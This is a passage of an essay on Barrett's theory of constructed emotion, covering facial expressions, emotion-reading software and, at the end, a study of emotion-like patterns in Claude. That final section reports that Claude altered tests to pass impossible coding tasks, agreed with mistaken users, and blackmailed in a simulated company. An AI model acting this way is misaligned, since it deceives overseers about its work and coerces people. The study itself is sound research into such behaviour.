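The Hadza did best when they could rely on pleasantness. This supports the idea that people everywhere can tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, and it casts doubt on older studies in which a smile was the only pleasant choice. On the harder trials, where pleasantness did not help, they still chose the expected face more often than chance, at 64% overall (72% for fear, 61% for anger and 59% for disgust). Among those with no schooling and little Swahili, who had probably had the least contact with other cultures, only the result for fear was reliably above chance, at 65%. Gendron and her colleagues discounted the fear result because it did not appear in the first experiment or in other small-scale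 societies. They may be right, but it fits the classical view better than anything else in their data.

The team had chosen only faces in which at least 75% of a group of Americans saw the intended emotion. That favored the American participants and probably widened the gap, although a universal expression should have been clear to the Hadza too. The experiments also tested only what people see in posed photographs, so they cannot show whether the Hadza scowl when they are angry.

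The Hadza may not divide experience in the same way. According to *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* (2026), they describe emotions as brief bodily events, such as pain, tension or a change in temperature, that accompany an immediate need like avoiding an elephant. They attribute their actions to the situation, not the emotion.

### Adolphs and the function of fear

Some scientists accept that emotions have no fixed physical marker but still think Barrett is wrong. Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, debated her in *What is An Emotion?* (2019), by Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett. He defines an emotion as a functional state of the brain, identified by what it does rather than by which cells produce it, just as an artificial heart is a heart because it pumps blood. In his view, fear is whatever state makes an animal defend itself against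 threats.

If Adolphs is right, fear could involve different brain activity in two people, or on two occasions, and still be the same functional state, so much of the evidence against fingerprints does not count against his position. Barrett answered that scientists have to decide which function counts. A heart pumps blood, but a lung specialist might say that its function is to deliver oxygen. She also asked who is right if one scientist sees a motionless rat as afraid and another sees it as confused and alert.

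Adolphs argued that evolution determines which function counts, because fear evolved to protect animals from harm. He added that astronomers also have to infer that stars exist, yet nobody concludes that stars are not objective. He also asked Barrett why she calls so many different events "anger". She said that they become anger when a brain uses past instances of anger to guide what it does next. This sounds circular, but Barrett's answer is that children acquire the first instances from adults who name those instances for them.

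Adolphs and Barrett also disagreed about animals. Adolphs said that a person and a fruit fly both show fear when they speed up to get away from a threat. Barrett said that an observer infers fear in both cases, and that a fly's brain probably cannot form concepts abstract enough for fear as humans know it. She allows, however, that many animals may have affect.

Neither persuaded the other, but at the end Adolphs conceded that Barrett had found a problem he could not solve, which was how to pick the correct function. His criticism that her studies cannot rule out functional states still stands, because they tested for physical patterns.

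### Reconciling the two theories

Adolphs also suggested in the dialogue that Barrett's theory covers only conscious feelings, not emotions themselves. Van Heijst and colleagues later used a similar division to propose a way to reconcile her theory with basic emotion theory, the best-known version of the classical view. Under their proposal, basic emotion theory would explain emotions as states that regulate the body, and the theory of constructed emotion would explain the feelings that follow.

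Barrett rejected the offer. She and 15 co-authors, many of them current or former members of her laboratory, replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025) that the proposal misrepresents her theory. In her theory, the concept of fear in the racing-heart example helps prepare the body for running, so one theory cannot explain the body's response while the other explains the feeling. The paper describes the two theories as "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they start from different assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

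They have a good case against the division of labour. Their point about methods is more awkward for Barrett, because if each theory needs its own methods, it is harder to conclude that the evidence counts against either. In 2014 she told Scarantino that the evidence disconfirmed the classical view, and in 2018 she and Siegel tested the two views against each other on a single body of data.

In a July 2025 preprint, *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh, Barrett and two colleagues showed that results can depend heavily on the choice of method. They reanalysed scans that Horikawa and colleagues had made of five people watching 2,196 short videos. Horikawa's team had reported that clusters of brain activity matched emotion categories, after fixing the number of clusters at 27 for everyone and using only the parts of the brain that best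 fitted other people's emotion ratings of the videos. The reanalysis used the whole brain and determined the number of clusters from the data. It found between 11 and 14 clusters per person, and on average only about 7% of the videos in one person's cluster overlapped with those in another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the information shared between the clusters and the emotion ratings was about 0.01.

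The reanalysis suggests that the 27 clusters were a product of the method, but it doesn't establish what the new clusters represent. The new clusters shared about 0.19 of their information with the scanning session, some 13 times as much as with the emotion ratings. Westlin and her colleagues considered this figure low too, but it raises the possibility that the clusters partly reflect day-to-day changes in the scanner or the person. They also did not re-examine two of Horikawa's main analyses, which had used the ratings to predict brain activity and vice versa. The five people scanned never rated the videos themselves, so nobody knows whether their brains differed because they felt different things. Westlin and her colleagues recommend scanning each person many times and recording what that person reports feeling.

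## Faces, emotion-reading software and machine feeling

Faces are the most commercially important part of Barrett's research because employers can film job applicants but cannot scan their brains. In 2019 the APS journal *Psychological Science in the Public Interest* engaged her and four other senior scientists to examine whether people express six emotions in universal ways, according to the Wall Street Journal essay that APS excerpted.

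### The 2019 review

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues tested what they called the common view, that a person's face reveals the emotion they are feeling. They reviewed more than 1,000 studies, according to Medium's *Amazon's A.I. Emotion-Recognition Software Confuses Expressions for Feelings* (2019). Ralph Adolphs disagreed with Barrett about what emotions are, and two other co-authors, Stacy Marsella and Aleix Martinez, worked in computer science and engineering. Adolphs and the fifth author, the psychologist Seth Pollak, criticised their own earlier experiments for using only posed photographs, such as a scowl for anger.

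The panel did not try to settle whether basic emotion theory is right. It asked whether the evidence was strong enough for the people already relying on it, who included software companies, courts and autism therapists. To treat a scowl as a sign of anger, the panel wanted evidence of four things:

- **Reliability:** angry people scowl more often than chance would predict.
- **Specificity:** people rarely scowl when they are not angry.
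- **Generalisability:** both patterns hold across studies and populations, including small, remote societies.
- **Validity:** independent evidence shows that the people scowling really are angry.

The panel treated reliability and specificity rates of 70% to 90% as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

People scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict. But they also express the same emotions in many other ways, and a scowl often has nothing to do with emotion. In Northeastern Global News' *'Emotion detection' AI is a $20 billion industry*, Barrett said that people make the expected expression "about 20 to 30 percent of the time". This rough figure covers expected expressions in general and counts as weak support by the panel's standard.

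According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, people can reliably match faces to emotions an experimenter supplies, but agree much less when they have to name the emotion themselves. Trobriand Islanders, from Papua New Guinea, thought the wide-eyed "fear" face belonged to someone who intended to attack.

Supporters of basic emotion theory can explain many of the cases in which angry people don't scowl. People hide their anger, and cultures have rules about when to show it. This may well be true, but it doesn't help a company trying to read emotions with a camera, because the camera records only the face that the person chose to show.

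The panel's figures are themselves open to doubt, because measuring how often angry people scowl requires knowing who is angry. Experimenters usually show people a photograph or a short film clip and ask them to rate their feelings. They have no independent measure to check the ratings against, and Barrett had looked for one in the body and brain without finding it. If a clip annoys people only slightly, the experiment will make scowling look like a less reliable sign of anger than it is. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that studies almost never address validity and called for research on how people move their faces in everyday life.

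### Reliability, specificity and base rates

The accuracy of an app that reports anger when it detects a scowl depends on how likely a scowling person is to be angry. The technical name for this probability is "positive predictive value". Reliability is the reverse, how likely an angry person is to scowl. The two are easy to confuse, and a diagram in the review mistakenly defines positive predictive value as the probability that an angry person is scowling.

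An invented case shows how far apart they can be. Suppose people are angry 5% of the time, and that they scowl in 30% of angry moments and 10% of other moments. In 1,000 moments:

1. They are angry in 50, and scowl in 15 of those.
2. They are not angry in 950, and scowl in 95 of those.
3. They scowl 110 times in all, and 15 of the 110 scowls, or about 14%, occur in anger.

A scowl raises the probability of anger from 5% to 14%, so it carries some information. But an app that reports anger at every scowl will be wrong in about six of every seven cases. The next table changes one number at a time.

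| Angry moments with a scowl | Other moments with a scowl | Time spent angry | Scowls that occur in anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| 30% | 1% | 5% | 61% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% | 75% |

In the second row, reliability and specificity are both 90%, at the top of the panel's "strong" range, yet two-thirds of the scowls have nothing to do with anger. A standard strict enough for testing a theory can therefore be far too lenient for judging a job applicant. The third row shows that when an emotion is rare, cutting false alarms helps more than catching every case. The last row shows that a scowl will look like good evidence of anger if a developer tests an app on clips in which half the people are angry. The same app will do badly in an office where people are seldom angry.

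Context can improve a guess about what a person is feeling. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams that seems to show distress or rage until the reader learns that Williams had just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. However, one photograph of a well-chosen moment proves little about faces in general.

In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), with Barrett as a senior author, studied photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated the scenarios for 13 emotions. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Another group's judgments of the faces depended on whether they also saw the scenarios. The actors were portraying emotions, not necessarily feeling them,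 so the photographs show what skilled performers think an emotion can look like.

### Six million videos

A much larger study, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, seems to point the other way. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues, including staff at Google Research, used deep neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to find 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. The videos were already public, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). The team measured how often each expression occurred in thousands of contexts. Each expression was associated with its own set of contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

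This avoids two of the main faults that Barrett's panel found in earlier research, because the faces were not posed for an experiment and came from far more places than a laboratory study could cover. Keltner told Anwar, who reported the study for the university, that it supports Darwin's theory that humans everywhere express emotion in their faces. The study's figure of about 70% describes how well the link between expressions and contexts carries over from one region to another, but Anwar misread it as the share of expressions that people from different cultures have in common when responding to social and emotional situations.

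The study measured the contexts of the videos, not what the people in them felt, so it cannot supply the panel's missing figures. A link can also be weak even if it is the same everywhere. If people in every region smiled in 4% of wedding videos and 2% of other videos, the pattern would be the same across regions, but 96% of wedding videos would contain no smile. And people who appear in online videos mostly live in the connected modern world, so the results provide little evidence about societies like the Hadza.

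Even so, the study is good evidence that faces follow some of the same patterns across much of the world, which would be surprising if each culture made up its own expressions. Barrett's theory does not require that cultures do this. It ties facial movements to the situation, and weddings and funerals have a lot in common everywhere. But it does not predict a figure as high as 70%.

Barrett's CV lists a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, "Debate about universal expressions goes big". Cowen later founded Hume AI, which develops AI to recognise and respond to emotional expression, so he had a commercial as well as a scientific stake in the question.

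A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), partly connects faces with feelings, using 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan. A neural network scored 31 facial movements and five related actions, such as putting a hand over the face. The researchers compared these scores with 12 dimensions of expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is closer to what Barrett's panel asked for, although watching a reaction on video is still very different from watching someone at work.

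Cowen and Keltner wrote an article with Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy to accompany the 2019 review. They argued that people express more than 20 emotions through the voice and body as well as the face, and that expression varies with culture and situation. They criticised models that use only six emotions and the face, and Cowen and Keltner do not defend the simplest emotion-reading products. They are more hopeful than Barrett that a better model can map emotions to expressions, but neither side thinks a scowl alone is enough to show what someone feels.

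### The campaign against emotion-reading software

Barrett was arguing this in public well before the review. *Articles by Dr. Barrett* lists "What Faces Can't Tell Us", published in the New York Times in 2014, and "Smile if you think robots can read our emotions", published in the Financial Times in April 2017. She was also moving closer to engineering, becoming affiliated faculty in electrical and computer engineering at Northeastern in 2016 and a core member of its Institute for Experiential Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Between 2018 and 2020 she led part of a National Eye Institute project under Martinez on the "computational space" of facial expressions.

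Microsoft, one of the companies the 2019 panel criticised, told customers on its website that emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 The Verge reported that Microsoft would retire its emotion-reading tool. Barrett lists that report in *Press about Dr. Barrett*, along with a June 2024 Guardian article, "Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?" Journalists clearly regarded her as a leading critic, but that is not evidence that she persuaded Microsoft to retire the tool, even though she had given a talk at its research division.

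In The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, Barrett said that movements of the face and body "don't have inherent emotional meaning. They have relational meaning." The article also describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Lauren Rhue tested emotion-recognition software on photographs of professional basketball players. The software rated Black players as angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling. Such an error would be unfair to job applicants whichever theory of emotion is correct.

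The November 2026 article in Northeastern Global News describes software that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. It also describes doors that a Canon subsidiary fitted in its Beijing office in 2020, which opened when someone smiled. The evidence allows for detecting a facial movement, which is all the doors had to do, but rules out inferring an emotion from that movement, as the software was supposed to do.

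Measuring facial movement is well-established science. The Facial Action Coding System numbers each visible movement without assigning it an emotion. Lowering the brows, for example, is action unit 4. Human coders train for many weeks to use the system, and computers can now do some of the coding. A program can therefore detect that someone's brows went down, but the evidence in the 2019 review indicates that this alone is not enough to conclude that the person is angry.

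The review leaves open whether AI could make a good guess about a person's emotion by combining the face with the voice, the situation and the person's past behaviour. It recommended research on such combinations, with machine learning as one of the methods. The headline on Barrett's 2024 essay, "Think AI Can Perceive Emotion? Think Again", goes further than the review.

The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes detecting a smile or a frown, which it does not count as emotion recognition, from inferring an emotion. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by such systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett's panel had listed the same three shortcomings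 in the same order. The drafters may have taken them from the review, directly or second-hand, but the preamble cites no research, so Barrett's influence on the law is plausible but unproven.

### What a feeling machine would need

How well a program recognises emotions is a separate question from whether it has them. Barrett's theory bears on the second question because it makes emotion depend on regulating a body and on learned concepts.

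According to an unsigned summary of her 2018 talk at MIT, *How the Brain Creates Emotions*, Barrett said that a machine would need something that does the job of a physical body, though not an actual body, and that engineers might build this in several ways. To acquire emotion categories like ours, it might also have to learn as infants do, by picking up patterns in a rich social and sensory world. A robot that has to ration its battery and anticipate when its motors will overheat might have the beginnings of a substitute for a body.

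Her more recent remarks on AI are mostly about other topics. In 2021 she wrote for BBC Science Focus that the comparison between brains and computers does not stand up to closer inspection. She also appeared on UX Magazine's podcast *The Promise and Peril of Boundless Predictive Machines*, about how AI models mirror aspects of brain development. In February 2026 she spoke to TIME about people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Pillay (2026), in *'We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands'*, reports that she thinks it is good if an AI can reduce someone's distress in the moment, but that healthy relationships also challenge people, and a good therapist will "hold your feet to the fire".

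None of this shows whether she thinks a chatbot can feel. Her most direct statement on what a machine would need to feel emotion is more than eight years old and predates current chatbots. A language model has learned a great deal about emotion concepts from text, but it has no obvious equivalent of a body to regulate. This suggests that, under her theory, it would not have emotions, but that is an inference, and she has not said it about any current model.

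### The dispute over emotions in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to 171 emotion concepts, such as "happy" and "desperate", then strengthened or weakened some of these patterns to see how its behavior changed.

Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, reports that the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude noticed that it had used much of its computing budget, and that Claude then reasoned that it should be efficient. The essay also reports that the pattern was more active when Claude cheated on impossible programming tasks by altering the tests, and that strengthening it made cheating more likely. Patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" led Claude to agree with people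 who were wrong.

In a simulated company where the model could resort to blackmail, it did so 22% of the time. Strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and doing the opposite reduced it to zero (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*). Anthropic's researchers concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions, but they did not claim that it feels anything.

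*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the patterns differ mainly along two dimensions, roughly valence and arousal, as in Barrett's 1995 map of mood words. That map came from judgements of word meaning alone, so a model trained on human writing could learn a similar one without having any moods. The model also represents the emotions of both speakers in a conversation, and its patterns for the current speaker overlap with patterns from stories about other people. Both facts fit the idea that it has learned what emotions are like in general.

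Amit Goldenberg and Barrett's former collaborator James Gross published their assessment in June 2026. They cite her work but make their own argument. They say emotions have two functions. One is to interpret a situation, so the same event may frighten one person and excite another. The other is to reorganise how a person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body, and these changes last for a while.

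They say Claude partly does the first job, because it responds flexibly to what is happening in a conversation. But they point out that human emotions do not have consistent patterns in the brain, citing the meta-analysis by Lindquist, Barrett and others. A consistent "fear" pattern in Claude therefore seems to them like knowledge of what fear means. They are more doubtful about the second job. They argue that the network's structure is the same each time it processes text, and that emotion patterns affect its output just as any other feature of the context does.

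Their first argument is weaker than it looks. Barrett's point about classifiers, that individual cases may differ from the pattern researchers extract, applies here too. The experiments on Claude go further than most brain-scan studies in one respect, because the researchers changed the patterns and saw the behaviour change. But a concept of an emotion can also affect behaviour. A novelist who thinks hard about desperation will write more desperate characters without being desperate. The blackmail experiment cannot show whether Claude was desperate or only using the concept.

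The second argument also has a gap. Claude writes an answer in many small steps, and each step takes in the text so far, so a state could persist through the text even though the network's structure does not change. Researchers could measure whether one does. Goldenberg and Gross propose looking for sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of response a model gives.

They would not count a model's lack of a body or of conscious feeling against it. They compare it with a frightened crowd, which can behave as one fearful thing without having a single body. Their position is closer to Adolphs's functional view than to what Barrett said at MIT. A model could pass all their tests without having anything like a body to regulate.
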